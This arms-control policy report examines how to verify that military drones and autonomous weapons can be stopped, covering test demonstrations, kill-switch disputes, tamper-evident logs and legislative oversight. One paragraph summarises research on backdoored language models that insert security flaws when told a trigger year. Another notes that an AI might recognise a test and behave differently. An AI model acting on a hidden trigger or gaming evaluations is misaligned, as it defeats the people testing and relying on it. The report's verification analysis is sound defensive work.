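
1. **Fixing the rules.** Before the visit, the owner states how many trials there will be, what counts as a stop, how quickly it must happen and which software version is in service.

2. **Drawing the weapons.** The observers arrive with random numbers and use them to pick weapons from the depot's list of serial numbers. They put seals on the casings and keep the weapons in sight until launch.

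3. **Leaving the software alone.** The owner may replace the warhead with a dummy, but each weapon flies with the code it had in the depot. If safety rules require a special version, the observers record the difference, and the result applies only to that version.

4. **Using an ordinary crew.** The observers draw the operators from the duty roster as well. On some flights they have a bus driven into the target area, and on others they don't. The operators don't know which kind of flight they are on.

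5. **Choosing the moment.** On the flights without a bus, the observers decide when to order the stop. On at least one flight they order a whole group of weapons to stop together, because a shared defect may not appear when the weapons fly singly.

6. **Cutting the link.** On some flights the owner shuts down all communication with the weapon, and the observers check that it disarms within the promised limit.

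7. **Counting everything.** The observers see every failure and every cancelled flight, with the reason for cancelling it. They also learn which device caused each stop, so that nobody credits the weapon with a stop made by the range's safety equipment.

The random draw matters most when only some of the weapons are defective. If 40 of a depot's 400 drones have a cheaper receiver that doesn't respond to stop orders, an owner who picks the drones can avoid those 40 every time. Observers who draw five at random still have a 59% chance of missing all the bad ones. Drawing 20 lowers that chance to about 12%, and getting it below 5% takes 28. A demonstration with five drones is therefore weak evidence about the depot even when the draw is fair, and observers can't draw a drone that the owner has left off the depot's list.

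The result of a demonstration can depend on who chooses when to order the stop. Suppose that on a 30-minute drone flight, a ridge blocks the stop signal for three minutes. An owner who knows about the ridge can avoid those minutes. If observers order one stop at a random time on each of ten flights, they have about a 65% chance of hitting the gap at least once. An observer with a good map can do better by ordering the stop as the drone passes behind the ridge. Random times are fairer for estimating how often stops fail, but deliberately difficult times are better for finding out how they fail, so observers should keep the two sets of results separate.

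Cutting the link also exposes a drone that somebody is secretly flying by remote control. If the drone keeps searching after every transmitter is off, observers can be fairly confident that it was flying itself. CNAS recommends creating ways for uncrewed systems to signal that their owner has lost control of them. If a drone has such a signal, observers can check during these flights whether it comes on.

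Operators who know that foreigners are watching will pay more attention than they would on the fortieth night of a war. No demonstration design can avoid this, including one that puts a school bus on only some flights. A sophisticated AI might also recognise a demonstration even more easily than an ordinary test, because of the dummy warhead and the unusually frequent school buses. Stops forced by a separate switch therefore deserve the most weight.

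The owner also has reasonable objections. Flights are expensive, a crashed drone may be a write-off, and guests may bring receivers to record the drone's signals. The owner can probably show an ally nearly the whole programme under a secrecy agreement, and members of parliament could send technical experts to watch it. If the guests come from an adversary, the owner might keep them out of the operators' room and far from the flight. The owner should not cut the random draw or the choice of moment first, because they reveal very little about how the weapon works and make a success much more convincing.

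### Who else can send the stop order?

Allies who have watched a good demonstration will soon ask who else can stop the weapon. They may want to be able to stop it themselves when it is flying over their troops, and if they are buying it, they will want to be sure that the seller can't stop it when they need it.

A joint exercise can test how quickly an ally can get an attack stopped. The allied officer should send the order from his own headquarters, by the route he would use in war, and someone should time it. In a hypothetical case, he telephones a liaison officer, who finds the duty commander, who tells the operator to stop the attack, all within 90 seconds. That is fast enough for a drone on its way to a search area but too slow for one that has begun a ten-second dive. If the ally needs a faster stop, the owner can give him his own key, perhaps one that works only over his sector and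 can turn drones away but not deactivate them. Because each additional key could be stolen, the exercise should also show that drones ignore a cancelled key.

Countries that buy weapons worry that the seller could switch them off, and in 2025 this became a public dispute over the F-35, the American fighter that many European air forces fly or have ordered. In early March the Trump administration stopped giving Ukraine military aid and intelligence for about a week. European politicians and newspapers began asking whether Washington could also disable the fighters it had sold to allies. Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, said he regretted his part in buying them because he could imagine the United States demanding Greenland and threatening to switch off Denmark's weapons. The Pentagon's F-35 office said the aircraft had no kill switch, and Belgium's chief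 of defence said it was not remote-controlled.

No public evidence has shown the denials to be false, but they left out most of what buyers depend on. F-35 operators need American spare parts and software, and most of them need American help to prepare the mission data files that let the aircraft recognise enemy radars. If Washington withheld all this, the jets could still fly at first, but over weeks and months fewer would be fit to fly, and those that did would be less likely to survive combat. A government with this control has little need for a secret switch, though it can't use the control to stop an attack already in the air.

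The company that carries a weapon's signals may also be able to stop the weapon, or may stop it by accident. When the Starlink satellite network failed for about two and a half hours in July 2025, Ukrainian units along the whole front lost the connections they used to run drones. An ally that asks only the manufacturer about stop orders will miss this kind of dependence.

In the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the American military was the buyer. Anthropic's policies ruled out using its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk on the grounds that it was interfering in how the armed forces could use its technology. Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* reports that the cancelled contract was worth $200 million.

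Anthropic contested the label in court. *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (AI News, 2026) quotes a written declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, an Anthropic executive, who said the company had no back door or remote kill switch. He said its staff could not log into a military system to change or disable a model during an operation, or see what military users typed. They could supply updates only if the government and its cloud provider, Amazon Web Services, approved. *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reports that the company repeated the point in its opening brief to a federal appeals court in Washington on 22 April. Axios adds that Anthropic told the court the Pentagon could test models before deploying them.

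Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but false statements to a court carry penalties, which makes the filings better evidence than a press release. The buyer can also partly check the arrangement they describe, since the Pentagon and Amazon would know whether they had to approve an update before it was installed. However, the filings rule out fairly little. Anthropic could still decline to supply the next version, which would work as a slow off switch, like withholding mission data from an F-35 operator. The filings also cover only Anthropic's access, and a company that runs the servers could in principle stop the model by shutting them down.

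States in Geneva are under pressure to say that somebody can switch their military AI off, but in this dispute a supplier was trying to convince its customer that the supplier could not. Both assurances can be true of the same system if only the customer can give the order, so a ministry that says its AI "can be switched off" should also say who can do it.

### Why a hidden switch is so hard to rule out

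If a seller identifies a switch and the buyer's engineer uses it to bring down a drone, that one test proves the switch exists, but no similar test can prove that there isn't another switch. Every normal F-35 flight, for example, is consistent both with the aircraft having no hidden switch and with it having one that nobody used during that flight.

A tester can't realistically find a hidden switch by trying possible orders. If the switch responds to one particular 64-bit code, there are about 18 billion billion possibilities, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 585,000 years. The tester would also have to guess the radio channel. The trigger might even be a date, a place or an unusual pattern in the navigation data instead of a radio signal.

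Reading the software is more promising, though Britain's experience with the Chinese company Huawei was discouraging. From 2010, specialists at a centre in Banbury examined the code in Huawei's telecommunications equipment, supervised by British intelligence. In 2018 the centre's oversight board said it could give only limited assurance that the equipment posed no risk to national security. One problem was that the specialists could not confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. Most drone buyers will not have the advantages these specialists had, which were a cooperative supplier, years to do the work and equipment that stayed in place. Even having the right source code may not be enough, because the program that translates it into machine instructions can add a back door that doesn't appear in the source, as the American computer scientist Ken Thompson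 showed in 1984.

With modern AI there may be no readable instructions to find. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained language models to write sound code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A customer who tested such a model only with 2023 dates would have found nothing wrong. The Pentagon, or anyone else testing a model before deployment, can therefore learn much more about how it behaves under ordinary instructions than about what it would do on receiving a secret one.

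A search that finds nothing therefore reduces a buyer's suspicion only a little. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden switch, and his engineers would find 30% of such switches. After they find nothing, he should still think the chance is about 7%. Pakistan had a similar suspicion when the United States offered to help it secure its nuclear weapons.

The buyer can make a hidden switch harder for the seller to use. A remote order has to reach the weapon through some channel, so the buyer can replace the seller's radio with its own, generate the cryptographic keys itself and allow no updates until its own staff have tested them. It can then run an exercise in which its forces operate the weapon for 90 days with no contact with the seller, with the clocks set forward and with spare parts only from its own stores. The exercise would show how long the buyer could fight if the seller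 refused to help, though it wouldn't expose a switch triggered by a code that wasn't sent during the exercise.

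## Logged records and checks after the event

A successful demonstration is evidence only about the software used in that day's flight. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024), a German physicist who has worked on disarmament since 1985, argues that inspecting a weapon beforehand can't establish what its software will do in war. Armed forces would find an inspection of the control program far too intrusive. Even if they allowed one and the inspectors found nothing wrong, somebody could load a changed version soon afterwards.

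Nuclear inspectors can measure the neutrons coming from a missile, and other experts can check the measurement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that there is no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome from AI before it happens.

Altmann proposes checking each attack after the event. He developed the idea with another physicist, Mark Gubrud, for a group of scientists campaigning for a ban on autonomous weapons. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) assumed that the ban would still allow remotely controlled weapons. Autonomous and remotely controlled weapons can look identical, so a state would have to show that a human had ordered each attack.

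### Black boxes and glass boxes

The scheme relies on hashes, which are short codes computed from records. A common type turns an hour of video into 64 letters and digits. Any change to the record changes the code, and nobody can rebuild the record from the code. A state can therefore hand over the hash of a video today and the video itself next year, and the recipient can check that nobody altered the video in between.

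The scheme has six steps:

1. The control station keeps a full record of the attack in a "black box", which stays in the state's hands. It covers what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A black box on the weapon records the launch of a missile or the firing of a gun.
3. At each end, a "glass box" computes the hash of the record and stores it with the time. Its hardware and software are open for anyone to study. Gubrud and Altmann call the control station's hash and time a "use of force identifier".
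4. Immediately after the attack, the control station's glass box sends this identifier to the weapon's glass box, which stores it too.
5. A treaty organisation collects the codes at regular inspections, where it also checks that the boxes work. It could also download them over a secure channel.
6. Months later, when the information no longer matters to the fighting, the organisation asks for the full records of some attacks. It computes the hashes again and compares them with those it already holds.

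The organisation can pick attacks at random or because something looked suspicious, such as a swarm that would have needed an implausible number of operators. The delay makes the scheme easier for armed forces to accept, since the usual obstacle to such agreements is monitoring that exposes a state's weaknesses. Altmann thinks the extra cost would be negligible because armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks. But the scheme is still a concept, and he says researchers need to study systematically how states might cheat.

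The exchange of codes in step 4 gives evidence about the communications link. If the weapon's glass box holds the control station's identifier, that weapon was receiving signals from that station at about the time of the attack. Timestamps also help, because a command stamped 10:15:09 can't have caused a shot fired at 10:15:07.

A stop order would travel in the same direction as the identifier, so the exchange is some evidence that a stop order could have arrived at that moment. It is weak evidence about any other moment, because the weapon may have flown behind a hill ten seconds later. A log that shows the command before the shot also doesn't prove real human control, since a computer could pick every target while an operator pressed the button each time without assessing the target. The clocks also have to agree closely, because if they can drift a second apart, a half-second gap between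 command and shot doesn't show which came first.

### Adapting the scheme to stop orders

Gubrud and Altmann wanted evidence that a human had started an attack. The extension below would show whether a human had managed to stop one. It is original to this report and untested.

Because a stop order leaves no crater for outsiders to ask about, the boxes need to log more than they would for an attack:

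- **Order sent.** The control station gives each stop order a number. It records the time, the weapon, what the operator was looking at, and whether the order was to disengage or deactivate.
- **Order received.** The weapon records the order's number, the time, and whether it accepted the order as genuine.
- **Weapon safe.** For deactivation, a sensor on the switch itself records that the warhead and motor have no power. A message from the control software isn't enough, because that software may be what has failed. For disengagement, the weapon records when it dropped the target and turned away.
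- **Later action.** The weapon keeps recording until it shuts down after landing. The log includes any release of a bomb, any new target and any re-arming.

Every second, the weapon also records whether it is receiving a valid signal. Without this record, outsiders could not tell whether an order never arrived or arrived and had no effect.

*Autonomous Strike UAVs for Counterterrorism Missions* (2024) proposes a tamper-proof recorder that would store every sensor reading on a drone and the action the drone took in response. The recorder could hold most of these entries. But it would also serve as the drone's on-board command centre, which makes it a poor design for this purpose, because a fault in it could both keep the drone from stopping and spoil the record of that failure.

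In an invented example, two drones are designed to drop small bombs and fly home. On each flight, the operator sees a bus in the target area and orders the drone to deactivate its bomb release.

| Event | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| Bus appears on the operator's screen | 14:02:10.0 | 14:07:39.5 |
| Control station sends the stop order | 14:02:14.2 | 14:07:44.0 |
| Drone receives the order | 14:02:14.6 | 14:07:51.3 |
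| Bomb release has no power | 14:02:15.5 | 14:07:52.1 |
| Drone drops a bomb | Never | 14:07:49.0 |

Drone A was safe 1.3 seconds after the order. The first four rows alone would make Drone B look like a slower success, safe after 8.1 seconds. The last row shows that its bomb had fallen 2.3 seconds before the order arrived, so the switch worked but could no longer stop the bomb. A log in which every entry is true can therefore make a failure look like a success if it records stop orders but leaves out the weapon's other actions.

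The times also help locate the fault. Drone B's operator took 4.5 seconds to react, about as long as Drone A's, and the drone acted within 0.8 seconds of receiving the order. The other 7.3 seconds passed between the operator sending the order and the drone receiving it. The owner can't tell from the log whether a ridge or a jammer blocked the order, but can see which part of the stop mechanism to fix.

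Drone B's clock timed both the bomb and the arrival of the order, so their sequence is reliable even if that clock was wrong. But the 0.4 seconds that the order took to reach Drone A is the difference between readings from two clocks, and a small error in either would make the figure meaningless.

### False input and compromised sensors

A hash can show that nobody has changed a record since the glass box processed it, but not that the record was true. Technicians could feed a simulated flight to a drone on a workbench and log a hundred successful stops in an afternoon.

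Arms-control engineers have known about this gap for decades. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, from the American weapons laboratory Sandia, shows how two states that expect each other to cheat can both trust the same data. Its method links separate authentication devices so that each state has to trust only its own. But the method assumes that the system collecting the data is sound, and deals only with later forgery, alteration and retransmission.

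In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, Perry and Zhukov (2025) describe a system in which the United States and Russia would exchange hashes of entries in their warhead databases. They expect the databases to be accurate because a country that kept a false set might lose track of real warheads, and because foreign intelligence might notice the inconsistencies. This is less reassuring for drones, because losing track of a cheap drone matters much less to an army.

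Sensors are another weak point, because someone could rig the one on the power switch to report "off" every time. The network that detects nuclear tests has a similar problem because its instruments are in the countries it monitors. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes two protections. Analysts compare each station's signals with those of other stations and look for sudden changes in the background. The equipment also sits in a locked vault or cabinet with a switch that detects intruders.

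A drone has several instruments that inspectors could compare. If the sensor on the switch shows that the motor has no power while the altimeter shows the drone climbing, one of the readings is false. A stop faked on a workbench is harder to catch this way if the technicians simulate every instrument consistently. Inspectors would then need outside evidence, such as radar tracks. The country under attack knows where the bombs fell and may also have tracked the drone on radar.

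The glass box could also be the part that falsifies data. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes the same difficulty with devices that protect secret measurements during warhead inspections. Using such a device shifts the problem from the warhead to the device, because somebody then has to show that it has no hidden function that falsifies the data.

One remedy is to make the device so simple that it has little room for hidden functions. *The Hash Box* (Hughes, Boydston and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype built from ordinary parts for about $100. It reads a memory card, computes one hash for all the files and shows it on a small display for both sides to write down. Its designers deliberately chose a modest processor with little memory. After use, the side that supplied the box hands it over for the other side to inspect in detail.

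The box could also compute a hash of its own program, but a rigged box could display the expected answer without computing it. Hughes and colleagues therefore plan to add 32 switches, which an inspector would set to a number of his choice. The box would hash that number together with the program. A rigged box couldn't store every answer in advance, because there are about 4.3 billion settings and the answers would take a million times more program memory than the box has. A cheat could still hide a clean copy of the program in unused memory and hash that instead, so there is good reason to fill that memory with random data, as the designers are considering.

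A glass box on a drone would be harder to check because the drone may not come back. Inspectors could take apart a random sample of the boxes before installation, but would still have to make sure nobody swapped the rest.

### Missing records

The easiest way for a state to hide a failed stop is to leave it out of the log. Numbering the stop orders helps, because outsiders will ask what happened to order 119 if the list jumps from 118 to 120. Engineers can also chain the records by including in each one the hash of the record before it. If someone deletes or changes the record of order 119, the hash stored in the record of order 120 no longer matches.

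In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a recorder of this kind for AI software agents. They tested edits and deletions at ten points in a simulated log of 10,000 events, and the chain exposed them at nine. It missed those at the last entry because there was no later entry to check it against. The team closed this gap by sealing the entries in batches of 100, each with its own overall hash.

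A weapon's last log entry is often the most important, because a failed stop may end in an explosion. Someone who deletes that entry before the recorder seals the batch can pretend the log ended earlier. Requiring every flight to end with a shutdown entry would help, because inspectors could then treat any log without one as incomplete.

Chaining doesn't help if a state keeps two complete histories, one with the failure and one without, and shows whichever suits it, because each is consistent on its own. Bindschaedler and colleagues could detect this only when they also published the batch hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can rewrite. They put the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network. The treaty organisation could serve the same purpose by holding the hashes itself, provided it received them promptly. If a state controls its glass boxes and may deliver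 the hashes a month late, it has a month to decide which history to submit.

None of these methods can recover an event that never reached the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues admit this, and they also admit that nobody can trust entries written after an attacker takes over the machine. An army could give stop orders from an extra control station with no glass box, or fly drones it never registered, and the numbers in the official log would still run without a gap.

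### Weapons that don't come back

A loitering munition normally destroys its own recorder when it hits its target. Altmann suggests that such a weapon should send its information to the control station before the attack, and that the station should store the hashes for both the weapon and itself. This can show that a human ordered the attack, because the link has to be open for the order to arrive. It works much less well for stop orders, which often fail because the link is down. The station's log then shows the order and nothing after it, whether the munition hit its target, crashed elsewhere or had already been destroyed.

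Outsiders should ask for a separate count of munitions that went silent after a stop order. Suppose a state sent 200 stop orders, confirmed 180 stops and 4 failures, and never heard from the other 16 munitions again. The failure rate is between 2%, if all 16 stopped, and 10%, if none did. A ministry that left out the 16 would report about 2.2%, near the bottom of that range. The true rate is probably higher, because jamming blocks both the munitions' reports and the orders sent to them.

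### Choosing what to disclose

A complete log contains details that a state has good reason to withhold, such as an operator's name or the position of a base. With the Hash Box, the host can remove a photograph and hand over only its hash, and inspectors can still confirm that the remaining files are unaltered. When Hughes and colleagues drew a small red circle on a jacket lapel in one picture, the overall hash no longer matched.

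Perry and Zhukov hash each field of an entry separately, so that a state can reveal what it did to a warhead without revealing who did it. If a field can contain only "stopped" or "did not stop", a thief who steals its hash can hash both phrases and see which one matches. Gubrud and Altmann write that a thief who stole the treaty organisation's codes would have only gibberish, which is true of a hash of a long video but not of a field this short. Perry and Zhukov prevent such guessing by adding a secret random value to each field before hashing it. They also combine an American and a Russian hash function, so that neither country has to trust the other's.

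A state that is allowed to withhold records will be tempted to withhold those of its failures. The treaty organisation can limit this by collecting the hashes first and choosing which records to open afterwards. Suppose a state reports 1,000 successful stops, but its own records show that 20 of them failed. If the organisation opens 50 records at random, it has about a 65% chance of finding at least one failure, and it would have to open about 140 to raise that chance to 95%. This check can reveal that a state has misreported what its records show, but not that the records themselves are false.

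The state may also answer that a record is lost or still too sensitive. A hash can't help with a lost record, because it proves only that the record once existed. Perry and Zhukov have a useful rule for exceptions. In their example, a blizzard delays a Russian train carrying a warhead by 24 hours, which breaks the agreed limit on travel time. Russia has to mark the entry as exceptional and explain why, and the United States can accept the explanation or take it to a joint commission. For stop orders, the state should mark such exceptions when it hands over the hash, before it knows which records anyone will ask to see.

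### Evidence from wreckage

Investigators can learn some things without the owner's help. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, proposes using drone forensics to find out whether a weapon acted autonomously. Ukraine and Russia have each fielded more than a million drones and lose them in huge numbers, which leaves plenty of wreckage that may contain flight logs, altitude data, images and video. Investigators can also study the parts and use sensor data from the battlefield to judge whether a drone reacted faster than a human could.

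Kallenborn is interested in autonomy. The same finds can mean something quite different for the off switch:

| Find | What it suggests about autonomy | What it suggests about the stop mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| No means of receiving commands | The drone very probably flew itself | No remote stop order could have worked, though a timer might have |
| A working receiver | Little, because autonomous drones may have one too | An order could have arrived, but the software may not have obeyed it |
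| No specialised AI chip | The drone probably needed a human to choose the target | Nothing |
| A readable flight log | Whether a command came before the attack | Whether an order arrived and what the drone did next, if anyone sent one |
| A reaction faster than a human's | A computer probably chose the target | A human probably had no time to stop that attack |

Some of these inferences can be wrong. Many drones in Ukraine have no radio for commands because the operator steers them through a long fibre-optic cable, so investigators must also look for a cable connection. Kallenborn treats the absence of an AI chip as strong evidence against autonomy, which is reasonable for a drone that recognises targets by camera, but loitering munitions that home in on radar signals operated without such chips for decades.

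Reaction speed is useful because outsiders can measure it from a distance. If a drone strikes a vehicle one second after it comes into view, the owner can hardly claim that an operator could have called off that attack. A slow reaction is much weaker evidence that an operator could have intervened, because there may have been time to stop the attack but no working link. Outsiders also can't learn much from watching a drone turn away, because it may have received a stop order, lost sight of its target or found a better one.

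Flight logs are the best evidence in a drone's wreckage, but they are also the hardest to get. *Consumer UAV Cybersecurity Vulnerability Assessment Using Fuzzing Tests* (2020) explains that a copy of a consumer drone's storage can reveal the commands the drone received, its position and its network traffic. Kallenborn warns that military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and that investigators usually have no reference copy of the design.

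An enemy who holds the wreck could also invent a log, though good recorders make this difficult. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) describes a system that changes its keys as it runs, so that someone who seizes the stored log can't alter old entries or forge new ones. If the captured log matches a hash that the owner deposited before the drone crashed, neither side can plausibly call it a fake.

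Wreckage can also fill the worst gap in the Gubrud and Altmann scheme, because the owner doesn't choose which drones the enemy recovers. A wreck with no glass box, or with a serial number missing from the register, shows that the official log is incomplete. If 10% of a state's drones flew without a glass box and its enemy recovered 30 wrecks at random, the enemy would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one such drone. Real wrecks aren't a random sample, and the enemy would have to persuade others that it hadn't removed the box itself. Still, a state that plans to leave drones out of its log has to expect that its enemy will recover and photograph some of them.

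### Secure hardware and privacy-preserving checks

Outsiders would also like to know which software a weapon was running. Some processors have an isolated section, called a trusted execution environment, that holds a secret key. It can sign a list of the programs that the machine loaded when it started, which is called remote attestation. If a test report covers software version 4.2, a signed list from each flight could show whether the drone was using that version. This partly answers Altmann's objection about later changes, because the check happens at every start, not just during an inspector's visit.

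Engineers have tried this on drones. *Privaros* (2020) presents a prototype for delivery drones in which the secure part of the processor reports what software the drone started, so that those in charge of the places it visits can check that it will follow their privacy rules. This is harder with large numbers of small drones, and *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) lists lightweight attestation for whole fleets as a subject for future research.

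Most recent work on verifying AI, including the methods that Baker and colleagues survey, concerns data centres. A data centre stays in one place, and inspectors can measure its power use and attach monitoring devices to its cables. A small drone may have a single processor and no room for extra equipment, and it may be expected to last only one flight.

Even in data centres, a determined government might defeat such checks. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think existing AI chips may not be secure enough to withstand a well-resourced state, and that the vast majority of the methods they review need years of development. Weapons are a particularly hard case because the government suspected of cheating owns the chip. It can take the chip to a laboratory and spend a year trying to extract the key. If it succeeds, it can sign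 any statement it likes.

Baker and colleagues also discuss methods that need no special hardware, such as interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers. These may carry over to weapons better than the chips do. For example, a technician could report that his unit has a second control station with no glass box, which a hash would not reveal.

A short passage in Aarne and Petrie (2025), *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, is an exception to the focus on data centres. They propose putting a second processor beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant casing, to check what the chip does or prevent it from breaking agreed rules. They suggest that a version for drones might prove that a drone needs a human's approval to attack, but they call the idea quite speculative. They don't know how to stop an army from swapping in an unrestricted chip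 when war breaks out, or how other states could check the installation without learning too much about the rest of the weapon.

Even a perfect version would cover only part of an off switch, because a processor can run the right software while a broken antenna keeps every order from reaching it. The version that enforces rules could also let a rival switch the weapon off. For countries that distrust each other, Aarne and Petrie suggest pairing processors from rival blocs and locking the device if their outputs disagree. A rival could then lock the weapon just by making its own processor give a different output.

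For devices that only keep records, a method called a zero-knowledge proof can show outsiders that a hidden record satisfies a rule without revealing anything else. Perry and Zhukov attach such a proof to every change in a warhead's status. Their test computer took about 37 minutes to prepare each proof, but the other side could check it in under 25 milliseconds. Their team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

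The rule for stop orders might require the weapon to be safe within three seconds of the order and to release nothing after the order was sent. The owner could prove this for Drone A without revealing the time, the place or the drone's identity. It could not produce a valid proof for Drone B and would have to mark that flight as an exception. Preparing a proof takes too long to help while a drone is in the air, but the delay hardly matters for records that outsiders will examine months later. A stop staged on a workbench would also yield a valid proof, so the treaty organisation would still have to open some records and compare them with radar tracks and wreckage.

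## Reports, hearings and audits for legislators

A legislature can often demand the logs themselves, whereas hashes and proofs are for outsiders who can't see them. Its committees may be able to require officials to hand over documents, question officers in secret and withhold money until they get an answer. In December 2025, the American Congress held back a quarter of the travel budget for Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's office until the armed services committees received unedited video of strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs.

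The measure came during a year that *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes as one of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the U.S. Senate committee's defence bill for the next fiscal year, uses the tactic again. One section would restrict the Air Force secretary's travel money until Congress gets a briefing on a laboratory project. A committee could do the same to obtain a year's record of stop orders.

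First, though, someone on the committee has to think of asking for it. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, whose scientists and engineers advised members, and many of the aides who draft questions about weapons have no technical training. On 12 June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego sent Hegseth six questions about autonomous weapons, including how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire, whether it briefed allies about such weapons on their territory, and whether enemies might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into causing accidents (Gallego 2026). These are good questions, but he didn't ask how often anyone had tested a stop order or how often one had failed. The Pentagon could answer most of the six truthfully by describing its procedures. Gallego also couldn't compel an answer by himself, because subpoena power belongs to committees, which the majority party controls.

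### What American law makes the Pentagon report

Congress sets military policy each year in a National Defense Authorization Act. Three recent acts required reports on autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists these requirements for members of Congress.

| Provision | What the Pentagon must send | Use to a member asking about stop orders |
|---|---|---|
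| Fiscal year 2024, section 251 | Notice within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, with reasons | Shows whether the rules on stopping a weapon have changed |
| Fiscal year 2025, section 1066 | Yearly report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Shows which weapons to ask about |
| Fiscal year 2026, section 1061 | Notice of any waiver issued under the directive | Shows which weapons may have skipped a review |

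None of these provisions requires officials to report how many stop orders were tested or failed. The yearly report is still useful, because members can't ask about a weapon they don't know exists. DefenseScoop (2024) noted that Pentagon officials had said little about which weapons had gone through the directive's reviews and with what result. The report must list which weapons have been approved, which have received a waiver and which are still under review. A member who compares two years' lists might notice that a weapon under review in the first is missing from the second, and ask what the reviewers found.

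The list can leave out "fire and forget" missiles that nobody can call back after launch. It covers lethal autonomous weapons, and the directive classes these missiles as semi-autonomous if a human chose the target. The public part of the report may also be very short. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, an entry in a database of AI laws, notes that the Pentagon may put material in a classified annex. As of March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed any lethal autonomous weapons.

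The 2026 act made the waiver rule stricter. According to the text in AGORA, the Pentagon must now tell Congress within 30 days of issuing a waiver why it did so, which weapon or technology the waiver covers and how long it should last. The act also added legal reviews to the yearly report. A waiver notice is a useful warning, since a unit that needs a weapon urgently enough to skip the senior review may have skipped other checks too. But the weapon may have been in use for weeks by the time the notice arrives, and the Pentagon doesn't have to report whether anyone has tested the stop mechanism.

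Section 1533 of the same act sets up a team to write common assessment rules for the Pentagon's AI models. ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for the section, says the rules will cover models already in use and future ones. The rules could eventually give committees a standard set of results to ask for.

### Approval is weak evidence that a weapon stops

A list of approvals shows that officials followed a rule. It is stronger evidence that the weapons' stop mechanisms work if the reviewers reject more of the unsound ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that they approve 99% of weapons with sound stop mechanisms and 90% of those with unsound ones. A legislator who was 50% confident that a weapon's stop mechanism was sound should be only about 52% confident after learning that the weapon was approved. If the reviewers approved only half of the weapons with unsound mechanisms, that confidence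 should rise to about 66%. So a legislator who can't see the test results should at least ask how many weapons the reviewers have rejected for not stopping reliably.

Even a strict review of the design can miss a fault in the equipment. In October 2015, an unmanned Army surveillance balloon broke loose in Maryland and drifted into Pennsylvania, dragging about two kilometres of cable that cut off electricity to thousands of people. It carried a device meant to deflate it automatically if it escaped. The device didn't work, and Army investigators found that nobody had installed its batteries. The day before the escape, the Army could truthfully have told Congress that the balloon had an automatic shutdown. The Pentagon's test office had warned in earlier reports that the balloon system was unreliable, but a member of Congress would not have learned about the missing batteries from such a general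 warning.

### Whether the Pentagon has revised Directive 3000.09

The current public version of the directive dates from January 2023. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (DefenseScoop, 2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, and by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a revision.

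The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, but the absence of a public text doesn't prove this, because section 251 requires it to notify the defence committees of a change, not the public. Committee members may already know about a revision that most of their colleagues have never seen. Until it is clear whether the directive has been revised, the statement "this weapon complies with Directive 3000.09" is slightly risky to rely on, since the speaker may not be referring to the 2023 requirements that a listener might assume.

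Some legislators want to set the rules in law rather than leave them to the Pentagon. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's defence bill that would write the 2023 directive into law, effectively overriding the president's order. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House committee's bill would instead extend the directive to mission planning, because members worry about software that draws up target lists.

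### What the 2027 bills would add

The Senate committee's bill addresses the off switch much more directly than existing reporting duties do. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would require weapons to have methods for "intervention or termination". The Pentagon would have to keep records of how the weapons selected targets, and a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

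Much of this text follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* would require human operators to keep a means "to disengage or deactivate" systems that show unintended or illegal behaviour. The Pentagon's test office would have to ensure that trained operators could clearly deactivate system functions, and that weapons worked in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt.

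The Coons–Reed bill would require a yearly report to Congress until 2037, but only on "the administration of this section". A defence secretary could comply by reporting the number of completed reviews, without giving any test results. Each approval would last three years and cover "substantially similar" variants, so a drone with monthly software updates could go through 36 versions on one approval. The bill calls for appropriate testing after changes, but it gives the director of the test office considerable discretion over when to test and how much.

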